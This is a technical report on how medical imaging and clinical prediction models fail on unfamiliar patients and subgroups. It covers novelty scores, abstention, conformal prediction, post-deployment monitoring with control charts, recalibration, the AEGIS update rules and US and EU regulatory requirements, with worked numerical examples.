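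Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can be highly confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula within each. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays in one region, where the gap between the network's scores for the possible answers keeps growing and its confidence approaches 100 percent.

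The proof doesn't strictly apply to images, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. But a network can still be highly confident about images unlike those it was trained on. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its confidence in the label "grasper" averaged 79 percent for instruments in familiar footage and 94 percent for robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs.

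Another score measures distance in feature space. A network condenses each image into a list of features, z, before it reaches a diagnosis. The program calculates the average features μ of the training images for each diagnosis, and a table Σ of how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image from that diagnosis is then:

distance² = (z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest diagnosis. The distance takes the covariance matrix Σ into account because an image can be unusual even if each feature is within its normal range. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. An image that is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of about 4. For an image two above on one and two below on the other, the squared distance is 80.

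The third score uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If three networks assign probabilities of 95, 90 and 40 percent to a patient's most likely diagnosis, the average is 75 percent. A low average or a wide spread suggests that the data aren't enough to determine the diagnosis.

### Pacemakers the model has never seen

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, compared these scores on chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using only X-rays without medical devices, then added X-rays with pacemakers. In a second test, they trained on men and added women. The AUC here is the chance that an unfamiliar X-ray gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one:

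| Novelty score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Distance, best layer | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The first three scores were only slightly better than guessing. The last row is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the layer that worked best in each test, and it was different each time. Even an AUC of 0.75 is modest. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the pacemakers would also flag about 45 percent of the ordinary X-rays.

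Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, softmax confidence had an average AUC of 0.53. Distance in the last hidden layer averaged 0.79, but ranged from 0.63 on the tissue slides to 0.96 on the brain scans.

A version that combined distances from all layers had an average AUC of 0.96. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading, because early layers respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner. The method did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. It also needed examples of unfamiliar images to learn how to weight the layers, and a hospital can't collect these for a problem it hasn't anticipated.

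### Unusual images and wrong answers

A model can diagnose an unfamiliar image correctly, just as a shift in a whole batch can be harmless, and it can misread a faint shadow on an ordinary X-ray. Softmax confidence was the weakest of these scores at detecting novelty in some tests, but it is hard to beat at finding errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical image collections without a distribution shift, and none of the advanced scores consistently did better than softmax confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that under subtle shifts, softmax confidence found errors much better than methods designed to detect novelty.

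Softmax confidence is not a good enough warning that a model's answer may be wrong. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) studied wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. They removed cases one by one, starting with the least confident, and averaged the error rates among the remaining cases at each step. When they ranked cases by softmax confidence, this average was 15 percent on chest X-rays from the training sources and 23 percent on X-rays from another source. The method that did best overall, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, lowered the first figure by only about half a percentage point and the second by about one.

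The average error rate with softmax confidence was 49 percent for types of skin lesions missing from the training data. Some of the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant ones in the training data. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures.

### Patients who look ordinary

Shortcuts make the problem worse. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with 70 percent of each kind shown against its usual background. They then tested it on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images such as pictures of numbers. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of the familiar photographs, the scores failed to flag:

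| Novelty score | Empty landscapes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75% | 48% |
| Feature distance | 69% | 1% |

Feature distance was almost perfect at detecting images that shared nothing with the training data, but it missed more than two-thirds of those with a familiar background. In a similar test, the network labelled 94 percent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

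A medical example is the model that recognised collapsed lungs partly by their chest drains. A patient with a small, untreated collapse has no drain, so the X-ray can look much like thousands of normal ones in the training data. The feature distance is then small, and the model may be confident that the lung is normal. An ensemble may not help, because networks trained on the same images can all learn the same shortcut. These scores check only whether the image is unfamiliar, but the error comes from how the model links the drain to the diagnosis.

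The networks in an ensemble sometimes disagree when the training data contains a shortcut. In an experiment with handwritten digits in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), the training images contained a perfect shortcut, and the networks were fully confident but contradicted one another on almost all test images. This pattern appeared only with strong shortcuts. A hospital that referred every such case to a doctor would hardly be using the model.

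### Abstention and the groups it leaves behind

A model that abstains gives a patient a result only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. Coverage is the share of patients who get a result. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises the accuracy of the remaining results.

But the improvement may not reach every group. In the earlier invented example, a model classified 10,000 patients, 500 of whom had a chest drain. Suppose it now abstains on 2,000 patients, including 304 of the 380 errors among patients without a drain but only 20 of the 220 errors among those with one:

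| | All patients | No drain | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results before abstention | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy before | 94% | 96% | 56% |
| Results after abstention | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Accuracy after | 96.6% | 99% | 50% |

Average accuracy has risen, but accuracy for patients with a drain is now no better than chance. These patients account for 72 percent of errors, up from 37 percent.

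In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this kind of widening gap in five image and text datasets. When the model abstained on half the cases in one text dataset, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

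The medical test used 156,848 chest X-rays and a model that detects fluid around the lungs. The model can use drainage tubes and other devices as a shortcut, so it may miss fluid in patients who have no device. As the model abstained more, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Accuracy in that group was clearly lower than if the researchers had spread the same numbers of correct and incorrect results randomly across the groups.

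Jones and colleagues explain the pattern by giving each case a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains on margins between −1 and 1. If a group's accuracy was 94 percent, it rises to about 99 percent on the remaining cases. If it was 40 percent, it falls to about 32 percent, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Groups slightly above 50 percent can also lose accuracy if they contain many confident errors.

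Abstention worked much better for models trained with GroupDRO, the worst-group method described earlier. With these models, accuracy rose in every group at a similar rate.

### The workload of referral

The 2026 studies below ran models on stored data, so they can show which cases a model would refer to doctors but not whether the doctors would correct its mistakes. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model, which combined health records with chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.74 when it gave a result for every patient. Averaged over a range of referral rates, the AUC was 0.71, so referring uncertain cases made the remaining results worse on average.

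The main problem was poor calibration for rare conditions, which the overall calibration figure hid. A model that has seen few cases of an illness may give most patients who have it a risk close to zero. It then counts as certain about the patients it misses and uncertain about those it partly recognises, so it refers the wrong patients. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the average to 0.76 but worsened overall calibration.

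*SpatialUQ* (2026) gives a more favourable example, using an uncertainty score for an existing chest X-ray model. The score selected 1,091 images for referral to a doctor, or 4.3 percent of the test set, and the model was wrong about 640 of them. Random referral of the same number would have caught about 275 errors. But the model made 6,399 errors in total, so referral based on the score would still have missed 90 percent of them.

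Referring 5 percent of the images raised the model's AUC of 0.808 by only 0.002, and referring 30 percent raised it by only 0.009. In a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, those rates would mean 10 and 60 extra readings. At five minutes each, 60 readings would take a radiologist five hours. The paper also advises against relying on the score under severe covariate shift, when a hospital might need it most.

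With a fixed threshold, a new scanner that lowers the model's confidence could suddenly double the number of referrals, while one that raises it could reduce referrals just as errors increase. Referral also burdens patients when no doctor is nearby, as with the rejected photographs in Thailand. A trial would need to record delays and doctors' decisions as well as the model's accuracy on the cases it did not refer.

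### Building a 90 percent prediction set

Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the split version, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe for numerical outcomes, the developers set aside some patients for calibration. With diagnoses, it can work like this:

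1. Train the model, then apply it to 999 calibration patients whose diagnoses are known.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, which is 90 percent of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or less, meaning a probability of at least 20 percent.

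If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 55 percent for pneumonia, 30 percent for heart failure and 15 percent for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 900 is therefore 90 percent. This is true for any model, although a poor one produces larger prediction sets.

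However, the 90 percent is an average. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92.1 percent of patients in a group that makes up 95 percent of the population, and for 50 percent of everyone else, the average is still 90 percent (0.95 × 92.1 + 0.05 × 50). Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's 95 percent prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

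### Why no method can promise 90 percent for every patient

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that no useful method can offer this without further assumptions. When features vary continuously, no calibration patient exactly matches the new one, and the outcome could in principle jump at the new patient's values. A method that guards against every such jump must give intervals of infinite average length.

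Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, that prediction sets are right for at least 90 percent of patients in every possible group that makes up at least 5 percent of all patients. A simple way to meet it is to use sets that are right for 99.5 percent of all patients. If these sets were wrong for more than 10 percent of such a group, they would be wrong for more than 0.5 percent of all patients. The researchers prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data.

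If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5 percent interval is about 70 percent wider than a 90 percent one. The extra width might be tolerable for a blood pressure forecast, but a 99.5 percent set of diagnoses could include almost every illness the doctor was considering.

### Prediction sets at a new hospital

Ordinary conformal prediction can also lose its average guarantee when the mix of patients changes. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, not the share of patients who get a result. If the group with 50 percent coverage grows from 5 to 30 percent of patients, as in the surgical unit, average coverage falls from 90 to 79.5 percent.

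*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version that corrects for this with the importance weights described earlier. The cutoff is the score below which 90 percent of the total weight lies. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which the method places at an infinitely high score. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that if the calibration patients hold less than 90 percent of the total, the cutoff becomes infinite and the set includes every possible answer. If 999 calibration patients have a combined weight of 999, this happens when the new patient's weight is above 111. Such a set is useless for diagnosis, but it is a correct warning that the old data contain too few similar patients.

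*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee requires much the same conditions as reweighting an accuracy figure. The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, and new patients must fall within the support of the old data. The weights must also be correct, but in practice they are estimates.

Weighting also makes the cutoff less stable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a loss of sample size. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of patients is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the weights from the surgical unit example, 1,000 calibration patients count as about 430.

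Even with perfect weights, the result is an average, so an overall accuracy of 90 percent at the surgical unit could mean 96 percent for patients without a drain and 76 percent for those with one.

### Separate cutoffs for known groups

A hospital can partly solve this by calculating a separate cutoff for each recorded group. On average, the sets then contain the right diagnosis for 90 percent of patients with a drain and 90 percent of those without. The model gets no better at diagnosing the harder group, so that group's sets become larger.

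Each group needs its own calibration patients. With only 20, the method still gives 90 percent coverage on average across possible calibration samples, but the hospital has just one sample. Nine times out of ten, the true coverage for its cutoff would be between about 78 and 98 percent. Barber and colleagues also studied guarantees for groups of patients with similar characteristics, which would suit someone who belongs to no obvious category. The intervals may have to be wider if the collection of groups is more complex.

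Separate cutoffs can also guide referral. If the hospital refers every patient whose set contains more than one diagnosis, more patients from a group the model diagnoses poorly will see a doctor instead of receiving a confident but wrong diagnosis. For the 500 patients with a drain, that could mean up to 500 extra examinations. But the hospital has to record who has a drain, and it has to set the cutoff using data from patients like those it treats now.

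## How hospitals monitor models once outcomes are known

Once a hospital knows which patients developed the condition, it can count the model's errors directly, without the assumptions that label-free tests need. But outcomes take time to arrive, and a small subgroup may have very few recorded outcomes.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, tells users to expect a fixed model's performance to decline over time. That may be too pessimistic, since several of the models that researchers followed for years stayed stable. But a hospital can't tell in advance whether its own model will stay stable.

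### From silent running to launch

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which a hospital first tests a model on past records, then runs it silently on live data, with its alerts hidden from staff. The hospital compares the model's output with what happened to the patients, then fine-tunes the model on the data from this silent phase. The silent phase also gives the hospital a baseline for judging later results, such as a sensitivity of 80 percent, that isn't affected by staff responding to alerts.

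For each prediction, it makes sense to store the time, the model version, the score, the alert threshold and the inputs exactly as the model received them. Reviewers need the inputs to tell a change in the patients from a fault in the data feed. Ötles and colleagues used the inputs to their infection model to trace its problems to medication orders. After launch, the log should also show whether staff saw an alert and what they did next.

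*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses to monitor its AI systems. It covers system integrity (whether the software is running and whether other IT changes have disrupted it), performance (whether its output is still accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits patients and clinicians). Each monitoring plan names the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and the action to take if a measure changes.

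Hospitals can collect staff reactions to a model's alerts long before they know patients' outcomes. According to Censinet, a vendor, clinicians at Stanford can respond to an alert about hospice care with options such as "Not relevant", and the hospital adjusts or retires the tool if too many choose that response. This is quick and cheap, but it measures only what clinicians think of the alerts they receive, so it can't identify patients for whom the alert should have fired but didn't.

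Patients with sepsis who had no alert are harder to find. In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, 830 of 1,000 patients had no alert, and 20 of those 830 had sepsis. A reviewer who read 100 of the 830 records at random would find only two or three missed cases on average. A hospital that can identify sepsis automatically from its records avoids most of this work, but its figures then depend on the definition of sepsis it chose.

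Counting too early also distorts the result. Septic patients usually stay much longer than others, as they did at the Tufts hospitals, so a report on everyone discharged by the end of the month would leave out many of the septic patients admitted in the month's last week. Hospitals can avoid this by waiting a fixed time before closing each month's figures.

### How long it takes to find a failing subgroup

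Suppose a hospital has 100 septic patients a month, five of them from one subgroup, and its sepsis alert catches 80 percent of septic patients in every group. If the alert's sensitivity in that subgroup then falls to 50 percent, its sensitivity for the whole hospital falls only to 78.5 percent.

The number of septic patients needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

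The error rates are the same as in the chest drain calculation, but 1.645 replaces 1.96 because this test is one-sided, meaning it checks only for a drop in sensitivity. The formula assumes that the hospital has a precise estimate of the old sensitivity.

| What the hospital tests | Fall in sensitivity | Septic patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subgroup | 80% to 50% | 13 | About 3 months |
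| The whole hospital | 80% to 78.5% | About 4,500 | Nearly 4 years |
| The subgroup, as one of 20 | 80% to 50% | 27 | 5 to 6 months |
| The subgroup, after a smaller fall | 80% to 70% | 109 | Almost 2 years |

By the time the hospital-wide test had enough patients, the hospital would have seen about 225 septic patients from the subgroup. The alert would have missed about 112 of them, compared with 45 at its old sensitivity.

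The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, but an exact calculation with 14 patients gives almost the same answer. If the hospital raises an alarm at six or more missed cases, it has a 4 percent chance of a false alarm and a 79 percent chance of detecting the fall.

The third row shows how monitoring many subgroups lengthens the wait. With 20 subgroups, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubles it. The number of patients needed rises only to 34 with 100 subgroups, so adding subgroups lengthens the wait relatively little once the hospital has accepted the correction.

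The size of the subgroup matters much more. If only one septic patient a month belongs to it, even the uncorrected test takes more than a year. All of these tests require records that show who belongs to the subgroup.

### Control charts

The calculation is for a single test, but the hospital doesn't know when the fall will happen, so it has to keep testing. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, which hospitals already use to monitor the quality of care. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. When the measure crosses a limit, the hospital looks for a cause.

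Hospitals monitor a model's results to separate two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter that any model shows, such as a month with two missed cases followed by a month with none. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is good at detecting small changes that last, because it adds up the evidence from one patient to the next. A simple version for the subgroup could work like this:

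1. Start at zero.
2. Add 2 points for each septic patient the alert misses.
3. Subtract 1 point for each one it catches, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm at 8 points.

While sensitivity is 80 percent, the total keeps falling back towards zero, and the chart raises a false alarm on average once every 254 septic patients, or about once in four years. If sensitivity falls to 50 percent, the chart raises an alarm after 14 septic patients on average, or just under three months. Four missed cases in a row would trigger an alarm. With 20 such charts, the hospital would get about five false alarms a year.

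To check calibration, the hospital can compare the number of events the model predicted with the number that occurred. At the rates from the end of the British and Irish heart surgery study, EuroSCORE would predict 76 deaths in 1,000 operations, and 28 patients would die. Chance would rarely move the count more than about 17 from the predicted number, so one year of data from a large hospital could reveal an error of this size. The hospital should also make the comparison within each risk band, because predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out in the total.

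Feng and colleagues caution that a fall in an overall performance measure doesn't show whether covariate shift or concept shift caused it, and they describe charts that respond only to concept shift. They also suggest that the monitoring team subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists so that it hears about new protocols and laboratory tests in time to prepare. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues for preventive and pre-emptive maintenance as well as responding when performance declines.

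### When alerts lead to treatment

Treatment prompted by an alert can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. To avoid this, a hospital might count only patients who received no extra treatment, but this introduces a different error.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain the problem and propose a way around it. Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where 100 high-risk patients had a 40 percent chance of deteriorating and the other 900 had a 2 percent chance. Suppose staff treat some of the high-risk patients, chosen at random, and the hospital monitors only the patients they leave untreated:

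| High-risk patients treated | Deteriorations among untreated patients (high risk / low risk) | Apparent sensitivity | Share of untreated high-risk patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 18 | 69% | 40% |
| Half | 20 / 18 | 53% | 40% |
| 80 percent | 8 / 18 | 31% | 40% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but its apparent sensitivity falls as staff come to trust it and treat more of the patients it flags. The last column doesn't change, so Feng and colleagues propose monitoring how often untreated patients with a given score have the outcome, instead of monitoring sensitivity or AUC.

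This works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. Doctors also use their own judgement, so that condition is unlikely to hold exactly. If the record contains the other information they used, the hospital can compare patients who match on that as well.

The second condition is that doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, even if they use judgement that isn't recorded. Suppose patients with a score of 30 percent have a 30 percent risk, but doctors treat the ones who look sickest, so only 20 percent of the untreated patients deteriorate. Under this condition, the 10-point gap between the true risk and the rate among untreated patients stays constant. If that rate then rises to 25 percent, the true risk has also risen by 5 points.

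But if doctors start to follow the alert instead of their own impression, the untreated patients become more typical of everyone with that score. Their rate rises towards 30 percent, and the chart may raise an alarm even though neither the patients nor the model has changed. Before blaming the model, the hospital would have to check whether treatment decisions had changed.

Feng and colleagues tested a CUSUM chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A program recalculates the chart's limits as data arrive, because the model's original performance is an estimate and the mix of untreated patients keeps changing. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that they continually retrained stayed well calibrated.

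Monitoring a model using only untreated patients is slow when doctors trust the model heavily. In the last row of the table, only 20 of the 100 high-risk patients provide any information, and if staff treated all of them, none would. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes such observational data from interventional data, which a hospital could get by hiding the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. Hiding the alert would give a much clearer answer, but it is hard to justify if the alert is thought to save lives. Feng and colleagues cite one such alert, TREWS, which is used for sepsis and was associated with fewer deaths and less organ failure.

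### Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

After an alarm, the easiest explanation to check is a fault in the data. If the laboratory has renamed a test and the model no longer receives the result, engineers can reconnect it without changing the model.

If the predicted risks are too high or too low but still rank patients well, the hospital can recalibrate. Logistic recalibration replaces each predicted risk using two numbers, a and b:

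log odds(new risk) = a + b × log odds(old risk)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Changing *a* raises or lowers every prediction, while setting *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Correcting EuroSCORE's average prediction at the end of the surgery study would require multiplying the odds by about 0.35, which means setting *a* to about −1.05 and leaving *b* at 1. A predicted risk of 20 percent would then become 8 percent.

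Recalibration needs fewer patients than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. It doesn't change the patients' ranking as long as b is positive, so the AUC stays the same. If the alert in the sepsis example still ranks the subgroup's patients well but gives them all lower scores, a separate recalibration or a lower threshold for that subgroup could restore the alert's sensitivity there. If the alert no longer distinguishes septic patients from the others in the subgroup, neither change would help.

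The model would then need retraining, but the hospital sees only 60 septic patients from the subgroup in a year, which is very few for a complex model. The hospital would probably have to pool data with other hospitals or ask the vendor to do so. The new model may also learn from outcomes that the old one changed. A sensible precaution is to run both versions silently on the same recent patients and compare them in every subgroup before replacing the old one.

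Switching off the sepsis alert isn't always the safest choice, because at 50 percent sensitivity it still finds half of the subgroup's septic patients. Switching it off makes sense if staff find those patients anyway, if they treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if false alarms take up too much of their time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists milder measures, including redesigning the alert, retraining staff and narrowing its range of use. The hospital could also tell staff at once that the alert is unreliable for the subgroup and keep it running for everyone else.

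Someone must have the authority to make these decisions. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review group modelled on the meetings in which doctors discuss cases that went badly. The group would be independent of the model's developers and vendor, report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee, and have the power to assign corrective actions. It would also follow a fixed threshold for involving hospital leaders, the vendor or regulators. Reviewing one missed patient may be how the hospital first learns which subgroup's errors to count, though a single case can't establish that the model is failing in that subgroup.

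### Update rules in the AEGIS framework

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn such decisions into fixed rules. Their framework, developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, appeared as a preprint in March and, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. It judges each retrained version of a model on a fixed test set that never enters the training data. Separately, it checks the version in use on the newest patients. The rules for a sepsis model in the preprint are, in order:

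1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 65 percent.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 66 percent, if its specificity is below 60 percent or if its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points lower than that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if 30 to 70 percent of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
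4. Otherwise approve it.

An alarm about the version in use can accompany any of these decisions. It sounds if that version's performance falls below a minimum, if it does clearly worse on new patients than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90 percent of the inputs have shifted. A hospital can thus learn that its current model is at risk and that no safe replacement exists.

The researchers tested the rules on intensive-care records from a public competition, with 4,067 patients in the fixed test set. They retrained the model in ten rounds and distorted some of the data on purpose:

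| Round | New data | Sensitivity on the fixed test set | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first version) | 72.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | Extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

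Round 8 seems to contradict the second rule. Its sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first version's, a larger drop than the 2.1 points that sent round 7 to clinical review, yet the preprint reports an approval. The rules also have a gap, because a shift in 80 percent of the inputs triggers neither extra monitoring nor the alarm for a major shift. Writing rules down is useful because mistakes like these are easier to find in written rules than in a committee's habits.

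The thresholds also need more patients than the size of the test set suggests, because only septic patients count toward sensitivity. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the initial training data (8.8 percent), only about 360 of the 4,067 patients had it, and the 2.1-point drop in round 7 amounts to seven or eight patients. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of fixed cut-offs for samples below about 500, and it seems wise to apply that advice to the number of septic patients rather than all patients.

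A second test, on brain scans, shows a disadvantage of a fixed test set. The set contained only scans taken after treatment. As the researchers added scans from before surgery to the training data, the model outlined tumours more accurately on that kind of scan but slightly less accurately on the fixed set, and AEGIS rejected the last five versions. This protects patients scanned after treatment, but if most of a hospital's patients were now scanned before surgery, the rule could keep an outdated model in use.

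Afdideh and colleagues describe both tests as demonstrations of the rules and all the thresholds as illustrative. The tests don't show that AEGIS would make better decisions than a hospital's own staff. The sepsis rules also use average sensitivity, so they would let through the earlier subgroup failure, which lowered the average by exactly 1.5 points. A hospital could add a minimum sensitivity for each subgroup if its fixed test set contained enough patients from each.

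### Whether local validation should replace external validation

Youssef and colleagues argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly, rather than treat external validation as the final test.

They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. A model's usefulness also depends on what local staff do with its output, which a test on another hospital's stored data can't measure.

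One objection is that some hospitals have no suitable data. *All models are local*, a longer preprint, considers whether such a hospital could rely on an external validation in a similar population, but says that there is no validated way to measure similarity and that hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and procedures. It recommends a silent pilot phase in this case too, and notes that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model.

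Small numbers are a bigger problem for testing a model than for adapting it. A hospital with 10 septic patients a month would see one from the example's subgroup every two months, so it would need more than two years to collect 13. Repeating the test every year wouldn't solve this problem.

Staff and money are also limited. Keyes and colleagues list the cost of monitoring as a difficulty for poorer health systems. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) favours repeated local validation but acknowledges that it may require more resources than external validation followed by surveillance. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues write that most hospitals probably can't assemble a large local test set, so they rely on other people's results, skip the test or give up on AI.

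One approach is to use a small test set with difficult cases added on purpose. At a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, researchers collected 250 random chest X-rays and 160 chosen ones, including poor-quality images and critical findings. Together these were about 1 percent of the X-rays taken there in a year. The researchers tested four models, one from an outside developer and three trained on public data. Sensitivity differed from the developers' figures by 20.7 percent (interval 13.5 to 29.1), and the gap for critical findings was 43.4 percent. One of the missed findings was air trapped in the middle of the chest.

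A few hundred images were enough to expose a large problem. The error rates on difficult cases aren't typical, because the researchers chose those images to be hard. Also, 20 or 40 images per category are too few to detect a modest decline. But a hospital could test the model on the same images whenever the vendor updates it.

Youssef and colleagues argue convincingly that external validation isn't enough, but less convincingly that it should be replaced. Their own example is Epic's first sepsis model, whose poor performance became widely known through a study at Michigan. That study was a local validation for Michigan but an external one for the hundreds of other hospitals using the model, which learned from it about a problem that many could not have measured themselves. Large external studies seem best for ruling out poor models and finding which subgroups are at risk. Local tests can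 then concentrate on those subgroups and on anything unusual about the hospital.

### What hospitals do in practice

Some of the 82 percent of hospitals that reported evaluating their predictive AI for accuracy may have checked a single model once, before launch, so the figure is weak evidence of regular monitoring.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards. It recommends that they at least set how often they monitor a tool, which measures they report and which results trigger a formal decision on whether to keep it. A manual audit can find a failing subgroup if it covers the right patients, but a hospital that audits 50 random patients a year will almost certainly miss such a subgroup.

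### What regulators require

For a long time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected manufacturers to leave a model unchanged after approval. This prevented harmful updates but also repairs. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the plan specifies which changes the manufacturer may make, how it will make and test them, and how it will assess their effects. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within its limits need no new submission. Farhad Abtahi, one of the AEGIS researchers, told Newsbeast that most AI devices are still "locked", so every improvement requires retraining and a new validation.

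A change control plan helps with a problem that someone has already found, but the FDA's incident database is poorly suited to finding one. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and colleagues of 943 events reported between 2010 and 2023, involving 823 AI devices. The study concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety, partly because distribution shift isn't an adverse event and so can't be reported as one. In the sepsis example, a doctor might report one missed patient, but the report wouldn't show that sensitivity in the subgroup had fallen from 80 to 50 percent.

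These rules also don't cover the exempt decision support tools described in the FDA's 2026 guidance, so monitoring those is largely up to the hospital and the vendor.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. They must include a written surveillance plan in the device's technical documentation, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026). The regulation has no separate rules for models that change over time, but manufacturers must keep collecting and evaluating data on those models too.

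The EU's AI Act adds monitoring requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed their start date. Like the US plans, the act exempts changes that the manufacturer has documented in advance from a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. Afdideh and colleagues note that it is still unclear which other changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

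The rules leave many practical decisions open. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that current guidance doesn't specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. A hospital that buys a model can settle some of these decisions in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to provide raw scores, announce every update and report results for named subgroups.
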